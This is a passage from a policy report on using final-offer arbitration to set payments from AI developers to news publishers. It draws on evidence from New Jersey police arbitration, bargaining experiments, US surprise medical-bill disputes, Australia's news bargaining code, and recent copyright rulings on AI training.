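Either side did far better by hiring an expert when the other had none, but the advantage disappeared when both had one. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side gains by hiring an expert whatever the other does, but when both do, they pay two experts for about the same result as if neither had. Both sides had experts in 31 per cent of cases in 1978 and in 82 per cent by the end of the study period. The parties chose whether to hire experts, so some of the advantage may come from better-prepared parties being more likely to hire them. Ashenfelter, Bloom and Dahl (2013), in *Lawyers as Agents of the Devil in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, think experts may have moderated their clients' biases in the early years, before nearly all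 parties hired them.

In 1996 New Jersey made conventional arbitration the default because the final-offer rule was perceived to favour unions. Kong and colleagues used 586 final-offer cases to estimate how 119 conventional cases from 1996 to 2000 would have gone under the old rule. The two sides' positions were 2.48 percentage points apart on average in the real conventional cases and 0.92 points apart in the simulated final-offer versions. The average award hardly differed, at 3.70 and 3.75 per cent respectively.

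The final-offer rule did bring offers closer together, as Stevens predicted, but the awards were less accurate. Final-offer awards missed the pay rise that would best serve the public interest, the main test in New Jersey's law, by 0.35 percentage points on average, compared with 0.19 for conventional awards. Kong and colleagues also varied the uncertainty in the model. Conventional arbitration tended to do better where everyone had a good idea of the right award. It also tended to do better where everyone was very unsure, because the final offers were then far apart and a compromise was better than either. The final-offer rule could do better only at some levels of uncertainty in between.

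The annual number of awards barely changed after the switch, so there is no sign that the final-offer rule had been preventing disputes. This is probably the best field evidence against Stevens's prediction, since the same towns and unions worked under one default and then the other. However, the state also changed how it appointed arbitrators in 1996. A computer began picking them at random from the approved list, and the parties no longer had a say. The effects of the two changes could have offset each other.

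### Bargaining in the laboratory

In an experiment, a researcher can change the arbitration rule and keep the arbitrator the same. In *An Experimental Comparison of Dispute Rates in Alternative Arbitration Systems* (1990; published in *Econometrica* in 1992), Ashenfelter, Currie and colleagues drew the arbitrator's preferred awards from the same distribution under every procedure. Bargainers under the final-offer rule failed to agree at least as often as those under conventional arbitration. Bargainers disagreed less when disputes cost more, and those under conventional arbitration also disagreed less when awards were more variable. Stevens was therefore right that uncertainty and expense push people towards a deal, but the final-offer rule didn't add to that pressure.

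Later experiments had similar results. Dorobiala, Pecorino and Van Boening (2024), in *An Experimental Comparison of Conventional and Final Offer Arbitration*, put the gap in the 1992 study at 10 percentage points in favour of conventional arbitration, and report gaps of 5 to 12 points in three others. In all of these experiments, however, bargaining ended before anyone submitted a final offer. Under the American Arbitration Association's default rules, by contrast, the parties exchange offers two weeks before the hearing, so they have time to negotiate after seeing both figures.

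Dorobiala and her co-authors tested both versions with 204 students and 1,530 short negotiations. One player knew whether the case was strong or weak. The other, who would have to pay, knew only that one case in three was strong, and made a single settlement offer. A dispute cost each player 75 cents. Under conventional arbitration, 41 per cent of the negotiations ended in a dispute. Under final-offer arbitration, 56 per cent did when the players talked before exchanging final offers, and 37 per cent did when they exchanged offers first. The difference between 37 and 41 per cent could be chance, but the difference between 37 and 56 is too large to be.

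Much of the trouble in the talks-first version came from offers that were too low. About 35 per cent were below what even a player with a weak case should accept, compared with 5 per cent under conventional arbitration. A player with a weak case who refuses an offer looks like one with a strong case, and the opponent will then submit a more generous figure to the arbitrator. Many of the students making offers did not see that this makes refusing more valuable. In theory, the less-informed player should expect to pay $2.70 a round in this version, compared with $2.22 when the players exchange offers first and $2.17 under conventional arbitration.

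The subjects were undergraduates who bargained over a few dollars with strangers they would not knowingly meet again, and they could make only one offer, whereas a licensing negotiation lasts months. The result on timing is still worth using, because a scheme can easily require both sides to exchange figures a few weeks before the hearing.

### Surprise medical bills

The largest trial of final-offer arbitration took place in the United States, under the No Surprises Act. Before the act, a patient treated by a doctor outside their insurer's network could receive a large bill for whatever the insurer refused to pay. The act took the patient out of the dispute, and the insurer and the provider (a doctor, a hospital or an air ambulance company) now have to agree on a price. If they can't, either can file for arbitration, and a certified arbitrator picks one of their two offers. The act also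 provides a reference price, the median rate the insurer pays for the same service inside its network.

The federal portal for filing disputes opened in April 2022, and the number of disputes quickly passed the government's original estimates, according to Claritev's *2026 Trend Report* (2026). The latest official figures are in the *Supplemental Background on Federal Independent Dispute Resolution Public Use Files* from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that helps run the process.

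| | January–June 2025 | July–December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes started | 1,186,812 | 1,372,563 |
| Disputes decided | 1,082,247 | 1,145,039 |
| Share started by the ten largest filers | 69% | 66% |
| Share of decisions won by providers | 88% | 85% |
| Share of decisions by default | 22% | 17% |
| Share decided within 30 business days | 37% | 62% |

Doctors, hospitals and their representatives started nearly all the disputes. Three firms, HaloMD, Team Health and SCP Health, accounted for 38 per cent of the disputes in the second half of the year. Just over half of the decisions concerned emergency care.

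In the second half of 2025, the winning offer was above the insurer's median rate in 87 per cent of decisions, often far above it. The Congressional Research Service's *No Surprises Act (NSA) Independent Dispute Resolution (IDR) Process Data Analysis* shows that the typical winning offer in surgery rose from about 3 times the insurer's median rate in early 2023 to around 13 times at the end of 2024, and in neurology from just over 3 times to nearly 17. Across all services, the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, puts the median winning offer at about four times the insurer's median rate, while insurers' own offers have stayed at the median rate.

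Defaults explain a small part of the providers' success. An arbitrator must rule against a side that submits no offer or does not pay its fee, and defaults in the provider's favour made up about 15 per cent of all decisions in late 2025. Providers also won 84 per cent of the contested cases.

Insurers say that providers exploit the process, and some are suing the firms that file in bulk. Providers complain that it favours insurers, according to Healthcare Dive. In May 2026 CMS announced a reform that cuts dispute fees by more than 85 per cent, standardises the parties' communications and creates a central platform (BHM Healthcare Solutions, *CMS Final Rule Reshapes Federal IDR Process Under No Surprises Act*, 2026). Clearer paperwork may remove some bad filings. In late 2025 the other side challenged 42 per cent of disputes, and arbitrators found 19 per cent ineligible. The fee cut is likely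 to encourage more bad filings, but the official figures end in December 2025, so they cannot show its effect.

### Why so many bills ended in arbitration

Suppose an insurer offers its median rate of $200 for a treatment and the provider asks for $800. If the provider wins 85 per cent of the time, the average award is $710. A provider that expects this has no reason to accept $200, or even $500, unless filing costs more than the gap between the offer and the expected award. A firm with thousands of similar claims can file one more at little cost, and it may combine several into one case. Batched disputes made up 31 per cent of decisions in late 2025.

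The insurer could win more cases by offering more. If it offers $200 and the provider asks for $800, the provider wins whenever the arbitrator prefers an amount above $500. Offering $400 would raise that threshold to $600. New Jersey's employers were in a similar position in the early years, but they hired experts and their win rate moved towards half. Insurers have not adapted in three years. One likely reason is that an insurer known to pay $400 outside its network would find it harder to keep doctors in the network at $200. Losing many arbitrations may therefore be cheaper for it than making higher offers.

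On this reading, providers filed so many cases because insurers consistently offered much less than arbitrators were willing to award and because filing cost little, not because of the final-offer rule. A conventional arbitrator who thought $600 was right would have awarded $600, and the provider would still have filed. The final-offer rule may have made awards rise faster, however, because providers often base their offers on what the same insurer previously paid them out of network, which can include payments ordered by an arbitrator.

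The size of each dispute also matters. A New Jersey award usually set the pay of a whole police force for two years, while a medical award sets the price of one treatment or a batch of them, and the next patient's treatment can lead to another dispute. The only limit on repeat filing is a 90-day wait before the same filer can start another case against the same insurer over a similar service. Failure to wait is one of the most common reasons arbitrators reject a filing. In New Jersey, the parties went to arbitration less as they gained experience. In the medical system, providers learned that filing was profitable, and disputes in the first half of 2025 were 39 per cent above the previous six months.

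### Which findings should carry over to AI licensing

| | Baseball | New Jersey police | US medical bills | AI licensing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known price range | Yes: public statistics and contracts | Yes: awards in other towns | Disputed: each side uses its own benchmark | Few published prices |
| Repeat players | Clubs, agents and the players' union | Unions and towns, every two or three years | A few firms with thousands of claims each | AI developers and collective organisations, but not most single publishers |
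| Cost of filing | A hearing over one salary | Several months, the arbitrator's fee and usually a lawyer | Low for each claim | Depends on the scheme |
| Ability to walk away | The player cannot join another club | No strikes, and the town needs police | None: the patient has had the treatment | The developer can drop the content or the service |

Final-offer arbitration should also bring the two sides' offers closer together in AI licensing, but not by the same amount. Kong and colleagues found New Jersey's unions and employers closer together under that rule than under conventional arbitration. But those two sides were bargaining over a few percentage points of pay, and arbitrators' awards tended to follow what others in the same county had recently received. Ashenfelter and Bloom heard people describe this as "looking up and down the street". An AI developer and a newspaper have no comparable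 awards to look at yet. Their first case would resemble Skubal's, or have even less to go on, since he could cite free agents' contracts.

A government should not expect the final-offer rule by itself to produce more settlements than conventional arbitration, given the laboratory results and the steady number of awards after New Jersey's switch. Baseball's high settlement rates are weaker evidence for the rule because there is nothing to compare them with. Kong and colleagues' simulations also suggest that conventional arbitration gives better awards when everyone is very unsure what the right award is, which is truer of the first disputes over AI than of disputes over police pay.

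When only one side hired an expert, the side without one won between a fifth and a third of cases. A regional weekly without a specialist would be in that weaker position against a developer that has one, and would have to pay for its own lawyer to get out of it. A collective organisation such as DPCMO can hire one expert team for the whole industry, take part in repeated cases and learn from each award, as the New Jersey unions and towns did.

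What counts as one dispute matters even more. If every publisher could file separately over every article an AI service had fetched, the scheme would have the features that filled the medical system with cases: many small claims, cheap filing, and agents who profit from volume. A single case every year or two covering a publisher's whole catalogue would be more like the New Jersey system. A developer would then face a few large awards, so it would find it harder to treat losing as a routine expense, which insurers seem to do.

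The medical system's default rule is the finding most relevant to the Danish dispute, where OpenAI's refusal was enough to end the mediation. If an insurer submits no offer, the provider's figure settles the case, whatever it is. Under the same rule, a developer that ignored the arbitrator would owe the publishers what they had asked for. That would give developers a strong reason to take part, but it would also tempt publishers to ask for an enormous sum whenever they expected the developer to stay away.

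Disputes over police pay, medical bills and baseball salaries offer no evidence on how offers and settlements change when one side can walk away with little loss, as an AI developer may be able to do by no longer using a newspaper's articles. A town cannot shut down its police force to escape an award, and an insurer cannot return a treatment that its customer has already had. A baseball club can give up a player to save money, but he may then sign for a rival.

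## Australia's news code and what the threat of arbitration did to negotiations

Jensen bases his case for the final-offer form largely on Australia, where he thinks it got Google and Meta to negotiate. Unlike towns bargaining with police or insurers disputing hospital bills, these companies could also leave. In February 2021, Facebook, which became Meta later that year, stopped carrying news in Australia for several days.

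The code grew out of an inquiry by the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), the national competition regulator. Rod Sims, its chair at the time, said in an August 2020 interview transcribed in PYMNTS's *Dynamic Competition in Dynamic Markets* that Google and Facebook need news but not any particular outlet, while every outlet needs both platforms. The government first let the two sides try to write a code themselves. In April 2020 the ACCC advised that they would probably not agree on payment, and the government told it to draft a mandatory code. The law took effect on 3 March 2021.

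### From designation to award

Under Australia's *Treasury Laws Amendment (News Media and Digital Platforms Mandatory Bargaining Code) Act* (2021), the code binds a company only after the Treasurer has designated it and named the services concerned. The Treasurer must first consider whether there is a significant imbalance in bargaining power between the company and Australian news businesses, and whether the company has already contributed significantly to the Australian news industry through its agreements with publishers.

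A designated company has other duties besides bargaining. It must give publishers 14 days' notice of any algorithm change that is meant to alter how it distributes content and is likely to affect traffic to news significantly. It may not treat publishers differently because they have registered or asked for payment.

To register with the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), a publisher needs annual revenue above A$150,000, a mainly Australian audience, professional editorial standards, and a primary purpose of producing news of public significance. ACMA had accepted 34 applications and rejected 12 by the time of the Australian Treasury's first-year review, *News Media and Digital Platforms Mandatory Bargaining Code* (2022). Registration gives a publisher rights only against designated companies.

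| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Designation | Treasurer | At least 30 days' notice to the company |
| Negotiation | Publisher sends a notice listing the issues | 3 months |
| Mediation | Mediator chosen by ACMA | 2 months, or 4 if both sides agree |
| Choice of panel | Both sides, or ACMA if they disagree | 10 business days to agree |
| Information requests | Each side, once | 5 business days to ask, 10 to answer |
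| Final offers | Both sides | 10 business days after the last answer is due |
| Comments on the offers | Both sides and the ACCC | 5 to 15 business days |
| Award | Panel | 35 business days |

If every step takes the full time, the award comes about nine months after the publisher's notice. A dispute over an information request would add a few weeks.

Only publishers can demand arbitration, and only about money. One representative may bargain for many publishers. Each publisher can take the same service to arbitration only once in 24 months, and the award is a lump sum for two years of news. These limits would have prevented the repeat filing that filled the American medical system with cases.

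Each side submits one figure, with no more than 30 pages of argument, and cannot change it afterwards. Sims hoped that the two sides would bargain again once they saw each other's figures. The Act makes this unnecessarily hard, because they can agree to end the arbitration only if neither has yet handed over information that the other requested. A contract made outside the code might have got around this rule, but nobody has tested this.

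The panel weighs five matters:

- the benefit of the publisher's news to the platform
- the benefit to the publisher of appearing there
- the publisher's reasonable costs of producing news
- the platform's reasonable costs of making news available in Australia
- whether the payment would put an undue burden on the platform.

The arbitration panel must also consider the imbalance in bargaining power. The Act sets no weights or formula for these factors. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin notes that the ACCC's draft left the benefit to the publisher out of the factors, and that the government added it before introducing the bill, as Google had asked. Even with that change, the Australian Treasury explains, the drafters ruled out any award requiring a publisher to pay a platform, although a publisher might get little or nothing.

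The panel must accept one of the two offers unchanged unless it thinks that both are highly likely to cause serious detriment to the provision of news in Australia or to Australian consumers. In that case, it adjusts the more reasonable offer so that it is in the public interest.

If one side submits nothing, the panel must accept the only offer or adjust it on the same public-interest grounds. This partly solves the problem with the medical default rule, under which a publisher might name an enormous sum whenever it expected the developer to stay away. But the test covers harm to news and consumers, not unfairness to the platform, so an award several times too high might pass unless the panel thought it would drive the service out of the country.

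### The stand-off of February 2021

On 22 January 2021, Mel Silva, Google's managing director for Australia and New Zealand, told a Senate inquiry that if the bill became law as it stood, the company would have "no real choice" but to stop offering its search engine in Australia. Prime Minister Scott Morrison answered that Australia doesn't respond to threats, DW reported. A senator accused Google of blackmail, according to Fortune (2021), and Facebook repeated at the same hearing that it might stop Australians from sharing news.

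Google did not carry out its threat and kept signing deals with publishers, as it had since June 2020. One was with Seven West Media, a television and newspaper group, which agreed to supply content for News Showcase, a new Google feature built on publishers' content. Facebook's talks with the government stalled, and Facebook blocked news on 18 February, the day after the lower house passed the bill. Australians could not see or share articles from Australian or foreign outlets on Facebook, and Thomson Reuters reports that the block also cut off government pages and emergency services.

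Facebook had taken the only way out of the code that Sims had identified six months earlier, other than leaving the country. In the part of his interview published by Competition Policy International, he pointed out that the rule against discrimination would stop a platform from dropping only Australian news, so it would have to drop news from everywhere. Sims thought this would damage the platforms and invite competitors to fill the gap.

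The government and Facebook settled on 23 February, as the Treasurer, Josh Frydenberg, announced in Australian Treasury's *Doorstop interview, Parliament House, Canberra* (2021). The government agreed to amend the bill so that the Treasurer would have to take existing deals into account before designating a platform, and would have to give it notice, according to *Amendments to media bargaining code* (2021) by Paul Fletcher, the communications minister. In their joint statement, Frydenberg and Fletcher also promised a note confirming that the code applied only to the extent that a platform made news available, so a company that dropped news altogether would owe nothing.

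The final-offer rule stayed in the bill. Facebook's Australian head, Will Easton, nevertheless said the amendments met the company's core concerns, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Facebook refriends Australia after last-minute changes to media code*. Parliament passed the amended bill two days later.

### Why the amended test rewarded early deals

After the amendment, a platform that signed enough publishers had a good argument against designation, and without designation no publisher could take it to a panel. The Act did not define a "significant contribution". The platform could choose which publishers to sign, what to pay them and which products the deal would cover, as long as the Treasurer was satisfied with the total.

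Some invented figures show how a platform might have reasoned. It expects designation to cost A$200m a year in awards, hearings and regulatory duties, and puts the chance of designation at 80 per cent if it signs nobody, so its expected cost is A$160m a year. Deals worth A$70m a year with the largest publishers would cut the chance to 10 per cent. If those deals ended on designation, the expected cost would fall to A$83m. Signing a group of smaller publishers for another A$10m a year might cut the chance to 8 per cent but would raise the expected cost to almost A$90m, so the platform has much less reason to sign them.

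Several publishers told the Australian Treasury that existing agreements contained clauses ending them if the Treasurer designated the platform. Each deal with such a clause makes designation less attractive to a government, because another publisher stands to lose money. In its review, Treasury gave this as a reason to keep the amended test. It argued that dropping the test might lead to designation, and publishers with deals would then have to negotiate again without any guarantee of the same funding.

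The review also argued that the vague wording had an advantage, because a platform that did not know how many deals were enough might sign a few more to be safe. This applies Stevens's argument about uncertainty to the Treasurer's decision instead of the arbitrator's.

### The deals

| | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements counted in the 2022 review | 23 | 13 |
| Timing | From June 2020 to at least May 2022 | Talks stopped in the second half of 2021 |
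| Known length | 5 years for two publishers, 3 for News Corp | 3 years |
| Estimated value a year | A$130m–180m | About A$70m |

Google's count was 60, because it counted separately many members of a regional newspaper group that had bargained together. The best estimate of the total value is A$200m to A$250m a year, which the Australian Treasury's *News Bargaining Incentive* (2025) takes from press reports. Google's figure in the table is this total minus Meta's figure. Confidentiality clauses prevent anyone from verifying these estimates, although the Treasury had received nothing to suggest they were wrong. In May 2022, Sims gave a similar figure of over A$200m in The Spinoff's *How Australia's news media bargaining code levelled the playing field* (2022), but the press reports may have drawn on his figure, so it isn't strong confirmation.

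Sims recalled that in August 2020 publishers had been naming total payments of A$600m and A$1bn a year, while the platforms insisted that news was worth little or nothing to them. The estimated payments were 20 to 42 per cent of what the publishers had named.

No Treasurer designated a platform under the code, so no panel chose between two offers. The Treasury's 2022 review called the code a success because the platforms had signed more than 30 agreements that would have been "highly unlikely" without it. But the Treasury was reviewing a scheme it was responsible for, and neither the platforms nor the publishers would show it the contracts. The number and timing of the deals are therefore better evidence of the code's effect than the review's conclusion.

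### What made the platforms sign

Publishers credited the code with bringing about licensing talks and deals. Nine Entertainment told the review that few agreements, if any, would exist without it, and Guardian Australia said it had led to the first meaningful licensing talks in many years. Both companies had deals, so they had good reason to praise the law that produced them. The ACCC had also predicted this effect. Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest No. 48, 2020–21* quotes the ACCC's chair as saying that without the code as a backup, there would be no commercial deals, only take-it-or-leave-it terms.

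Google's behaviour is the best evidence that the threat of arbitration affected negotiations. Its list of Australian deals begins in June 2020, two months after the government ordered a mandatory code. The government later rewrote the designation test in a way that rewarded platforms for signing deals. Google signed Seven West Media before that change, so it was not simply responding to the reward, though ministers may have hinted that deals would count in the designation decision.

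Google's complaints also centred on what an arbitrator might do. In an open letter, Silva called the code an "unmanageable financial and operational risk". Google's *Answering your top questions about the News Media Bargaining Code* objected to an "unpredictable process" that considered only one side's costs. The Act as passed counts both sides' costs. But Google also wanted narrower rules on notice of algorithm changes, so it had reasons unrelated to arbitration for avoiding designation.

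Meta's deals fit the threat of designation better than a direct threat of arbitration. Meta resumed negotiations after the amendment to the designation test, signed deals with 13 news businesses and then stopped. In July 2021 it told SBS, a public broadcaster, that it would not enter negotiations, and it turned down The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public. Both had registered under the code by the time of the review, and both had deals with Google. If registration alone had let them demand arbitration, Meta would have had to bargain or submit a final offer. Meta said its budget for such content was limited, but it would have behaved the same way if it thought it had signed enough deals to avoid designation.

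Sims wrote in 2022 that the hope had been for the threat of arbitration to produce deals, but that they were "achieved with the threat of designation". He believed that the platforms had probably signed companies employing well over 95 per cent of Australian journalists, which would make a strong case for a significant contribution. But platforms feared designation in large part because arbitration could follow. A Treasurer who could only order a platform to publish its algorithm changes would have had much less leverage.

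Public pressure explains the end of Facebook's block better than it explains the deals. The New Daily (2021) reported that Facebook reversed the block after a backlash, and a company that had just blocked emergency services' pages had good reason to settle quickly. That pressure may also have faded by late 2021, when Meta stopped negotiating. But it cannot explain the deals Google made before the block.

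Google might also have paid Australian publishers without the code, since it already had plans to pay for news elsewhere. Derwin reported in Business Insider that Google signed an agreement with French publishers the day before it threatened to withdraw its search engine from Australia. But Google was under legal pressure in France too. According to Sims, it had offered French publishers nothing until the competition authority told it that it had to make an offer.

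The French agreement was worth US$76m in total for 121 publishers, according to Reset.Tech Australia's *Australia's News Media Bargaining Code*. That is about A$100m, so even if Google had paid it all in one year, it would have paid less than its estimated annual payments in Australia, which has far fewer people. Google's existing plans probably influenced the form of the Australian deals, since it could put publishers' content into a product it was already launching. The Australian law more likely explains the higher sums. However, French publishers got a deal without the threat of a final-offer panel, so the final-offer rule was not necessary to get Google to pay something.

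According to the 2022 review, most of the deals were expected to expire within two or three years, and the next round would arguably be a critical test of the code. Meta said in 2024 that it would not renew its deals. In April 2026 the government published draft legislation to charge large platforms a levy if they do not sign deals, according to MLex's *Australia releases draft legislation to update media-bargaining code* (2026).

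### Whether the method suited the dispute

The economists Cristina Caffarra and Gregory Crawford made the most developed argument for the design before the stand-off, in ProMarket, a competition-policy publication. Caffarra had once advised News Corp, and both had consulted for Apple, though not on this question. They called the code "decentralized regulation". A regulator that sets a price or a tax has to work out what news is worth to a platform, which it knows less about than the companies do. Under the code, the regulator decides only that some payment is due, and the two sides work out how much.

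A standard model of bargaining can explain the publishers' weakness. Two parties divide the gain from making a deal, and what each gets depends on what it would have without one. Suppose that Google earns A$100m a year from a service that carries two newspapers, A$95m if it carries one and A$40m if it carries neither. These figures are invented, and they leave out what the newspapers gain from the traffic. When Google bargains with each newspaper separately, it can still carry the other, so it stands to lose only A$5m if a deal fails. An even split gives each newspaper A$2.5m. If the newspapers bargain together, Google stands to lose A$60m, and an even split gives them A$30m in total.

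According to Caffarra and Crawford, arbitration gives a similar benefit to a newspaper that bargains alone, because the newspaper can argue before the arbitrator that it deserves a share of the A$60m, not just half of the A$5m. The rule against discrimination also helps because it stops Google from replacing Australian news with foreign news. Caffarra and Crawford expected the final-offer rule to bring the two sides' figures closer together and to produce agreements without a hearing.

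Allan Fels, the former ACCC chair who interviewed Sims, doubted that the final-offer rule would work in this dispute. He suggested that it works well when the parties are not far apart, everyone knows the industry and people agree on the principles. Here, the parties seemed "a million miles from one another" and the numbers were hard to find.

Sims replied that these difficulties were reasons to use the method. The ACCC had been unable to get the data it needed from the platforms. He thought that in conventional arbitration the two sides would name figures at opposite extremes, leaving the arbitrator with a calculation that could take one or two years. Under the final-offer rule, each side has to submit "a real bid", because an extreme claim would lose to a reasonable one. His argument partly answers the objection that a conventional arbitrator with a deadline could be just as fast, since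 that arbitrator would still have to work out an exact sum in the time available, while a final-offer panel only has to choose the better of two.

The standard model of final-offer arbitration supports Sims's view on inflated claims. Suppose both sides think that the panel's preferred payment to all publishers together has a median of A$200m a year and a standard deviation of A$100m. The publishers would ask for about A$325m and the platforms would offer about A$75m. If the publishers asked for A$600m instead and the platforms' offer stayed the same, the publishers would win only about 8 per cent of the time, and their average award would fall from A$200m to A$119m. But even if both sides made their best offers, they would be about A$250m apart, and the panel would have to choose one offer without a compromise.

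An arbitrator needs some idea of the right price to judge which offer is nearer to it, and David Walker argued that nobody had one for links to news. In *Why "final offer arbitration" is Russian Roulette for Google*, a post on the Australian policy blog Club Troppo, he accepted that the method works where there is plenty of market data, as in baseball. The only price he saw for news links was zero, because publishers charge nobody else for them and don't block search engines, though they easily could. An economist on the panel might therefore decide that Google should pay nothing, while a lawyer might settle on ten cents a story. Walker thought Google was making deals because it couldn't know which kind of arbitrator it would face.

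Walker's two arbitrators resemble the two camps in the earlier licence example, where the parties' best offers moved far apart or no stable pair of offers existed. Sims and Walker also measured value differently. Walker asked what Google gains from linking to one publisher, while Sims asked people to imagine Google or Facebook without any news and argued that users would value the services much less. In the two-newspaper example, the value is A$5m on Walker's approach and A$60m on Sims's. The Act requires the panel to consider the benefit of the particular publisher's news, which supports Walker's reading, and also the imbalance between the platform and Australian news businesses in general, which supports Sims's. A platform that could not tell which reading a panel would adopt had good reason to fear arbitration.

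Walker and Sims therefore agree that fear of an unpredictable panel was much of the reason Google signed, as Stevens would have expected, but they disagree about whether the payments were fair. If Walker is right, the payments of A$200m to A$250m a year reflect how much the platforms wanted to avoid arbitration and designation, and are poor evidence of what the news was worth. Under the earlier model, the more cautious side gets the worse settlement, and here that side may have been Google.

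Caffarra and Crawford expected the bargaining to reveal the value, with each side using its right to information to learn what the other would lose without a deal. That did not happen under the code, because publishers could use the Act's information requests only after arbitration had begun. Publishers made their deals without those requests, and the confidentiality clauses keep other publishers from learning the prices. The Australian deals therefore give an arbitrator valuing a newspaper's content for an AI developer little more than a rough total for a different use.

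The Council of Europe's resolution would also let publishers seek arbitration against a company that refuses to negotiate, even if the company has not been designated. SBS could have used such a right against Meta in July 2021. Australia's experience doesn't show whether Meta would then have signed a deal, gone to arbitration or blocked news again.

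## Deciding who is covered, which uses count and what starts arbitration

SBS could not take Meta to arbitration in 2021 because only the Treasurer could bring Meta under the Australian code, and he did not. A similar law for AI has to specify who can start a case and against which companies. Both choices depend on whether the law bases the content owner's claim on copyright or on a separate duty to bargain.

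### Copyright or a duty to bargain

Under a copyright scheme, the owner argues that the developer needs a licence, and the arbitrator sets the price of that licence. Under a duty to bargain, the law makes certain companies negotiate payment whether or not they have infringed copyright. Australia chose a duty to bargain, and its code covers links to news articles, which publishers normally can't forbid under copyright.

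The choice matters most while courts disagree about training. Suppose a training licence for a news archive is worth $20m a year if the law requires one and nothing if it doesn't, and both sides think the two outcomes are equally likely. If the copyright statute gives no further guidance, the arbitrator has to guess how to treat that uncertainty. Some arbitrators would settle the legal question themselves and prefer either $20m or zero, leaving them as far apart as the two camps in the earlier example where no pair of offers was stable. Others would allow for the odds and prefer $10m. If the statute requires the arbitrator to assume that the developer needs a licence, the preferred award is about $20m, and the developer pays twice what its legal risk would justify.

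A duty to bargain also takes the legal question away from the arbitrator, but the statute must then define what the payment is for, since the developer is no longer paying to avoid a lawsuit. Australia attempted this with a list of factors, starting with the benefit of the news to the platform. If a supreme court held that training needs no permission, a developer paying under a copyright award would ask to stop, while one paying under a duty to bargain would still owe the money.

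A duty to bargain needs a reason why one company must pay when a rival that copies the same pages does not. The usual reason is market power, so the duty covers only a few large firms. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the British competition regulator, heard an objection to this unequal treatment when it consulted on rules for Google's use of web content in AI. Its *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) reports that the International Centre for Law and Economics warned of a two-tier system, in which Google would need publishers' consent for grounding while other AI developers would be subject only to ordinary copyright law.

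Two other respondents, Todd Davies and Spencer Cohen, wanted a mandatory licensing scheme because they thought a legal right alone was too weak. The EU's 2019 copyright directive let press publishers refuse the use of their articles or charge for it, but in their account Google's stronger bargaining position undermined that right. The Danish publishers had much the same experience with Meta and ByteDance.

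### Where the courts have divided

Three American rulings in 2025 differed on when training AI on copyrighted work is fair use, so a copyright scheme could take little for granted. In February, a federal judge in Delaware rejected a fair-use defence from Ross Intelligence, a start-up that had used Thomson Reuters's summaries of court decisions to train a legal search tool that did not generate text. In June, two judges in California ruled on generative models within days of each other. One ruled in the Anthropic case that training on books was fair use. The other, Vince Chhabria, ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had brought too little evidence of harm to their sales. He added that training without permission would be unlawful in many cases, because a model can flood the market with works that compete with the originals.

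The judges also disagreed about whether a lost licence fee counts as harm. The Delaware judge counted the possible market for AI training data. Both California judges refused to, and Chhabria called the argument circular, since an owner always loses a fee if the use is assumed to require payment. An American arbitrator who followed the California judges would find it hard to say what a newspaper had lost through training alone. The publishers' pending case against OpenAI in New York may settle some of this for news.

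The EU's 2019 copyright directive allows text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of content, unless the owner has reserved its rights. In Denmark, many owners have done so, including the public broadcaster DR and the newspaper group JP/Politikens Hus, according to IRIS, the European Audiovisual Observatory's legal newsletter. Owners that opt out can sell licences individually or collectively. Under a Danish copyright scheme, an owner that had not opted out would therefore have a weak claim to payment for training. The scheme would also need a rule for copies that developers made before an owner opted out.

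Two German rulings suggest how far the exception might extend. In November 2025, a Munich court held OpenAI liable because its models had memorised song lyrics and could reproduce them, which the court treated as copying outside the exception. In December, the appeal court in Hamburg found that the exception protected LAION, a non-profit that had copied a photographer's picture while building a dataset of images and captions. The two findings are compatible, but they make the line between free and paid use depend on what a model has memorised, which a publisher cannot see. A Hungarian court has also asked the EU's Court of Justice whether a chatbot's answer drawn from a press article infringes the publisher's rights. The Court's answer will bind courts throughout the EU.

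A week before the Munich judgment, the English High Court took nearly the opposite view of what a model is. Getty Images had sued Stability AI over an image generator trained on its photographs. The judge held that the model did not store copies and so was not itself an infringing copy. Getty had already dropped its claim about the training because it could not show that any training had happened in the United Kingdom.

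Training abroad is a serious problem for any national copyright scheme, because copyright is territorial and a developer can train in a country whose law allows it. The Rights Alliance's *The Ministry of Culture publishes the expert group's recommendations on copyright* (2025) describes a solution proposed by a majority of the Danish culture ministry's expert group on copyright. Copyright law would treat the release of a model on the European market as communicating its training content to the public, wherever the training took place. Without a rule like this, a Danish arbitrator in a copyright scheme could probably set a price for grounding for Danish users more safely than for training in Texas.

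The UK Parliament has not provided an answer either. *Committee publishes Government response to AI and copyright report* (Currier, 2026) quotes a notice confirming that the British government no longer favours a broad exception for AI training with an opt-out. This removes one threat to content owners but does not change the law.

### Britain's long route to final offers

The UK already has a final-offer law that covers far more than news, and it rests on a duty to deal fairly, with no need to prove infringement. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lets the CMA designate a firm as having "strategic market status", meaning it has large, lasting market power in a digital activity and is strategically important there. The CMA can then impose conduct requirements on the firm, including one to trade on fair and reasonable terms.

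Under section 38 of the Act, *Power to adopt final offer mechanism*, the CMA can call for offers only if three conditions are met. The dispute must concern a transaction in which the designated firm supplies the other party, or acquires or uses that party's goods or services. The firm must have breached an enforcement order by failing to agree fair payment terms. The CMA must conclude that it could not deal with the breach satisfactorily within a reasonable time using any of its other digital-markets powers.

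Google met the first precondition when the CMA designated it in general search on 10 October 2025. In June 2026, the CMA imposed a requirement on how Google uses publishers' content, but it is not a fair-terms requirement and does not oblige Google to pay.

| Step towards final offers | Position after the June 2026 decision |
|---|---|
| CMA designates the firm | Done for Google in general search |
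| CMA imposes a fair-terms requirement | Not done |
| CMA finds that Google broke it | Needs the requirement first |
| CMA issues an enforcement order | Needs the finding first |
| Google breaks the order by not agreeing fair payment | Needs the order first |
| CMA finds its other powers inadequate | Needs the second breach first |
| CMA requires Google's offer and invites the publisher's | Not available |

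The UK's route to final-offer arbitration is deliberately long. The government's *Final offer mechanism* (2023) presents the tool as a last resort, expected to be useful mainly in long disputes over complex payment terms where one side knows more than the other. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can set prices directly, but the government thought the regulator might struggle to work out a fair price in a fast-moving market. Under the mechanism, the CMA would first gather information and share it between the parties so that both could make informed bids. This would reduce the advantage that final-offer arbitration can give the better-informed side, but only at the very end of the process.

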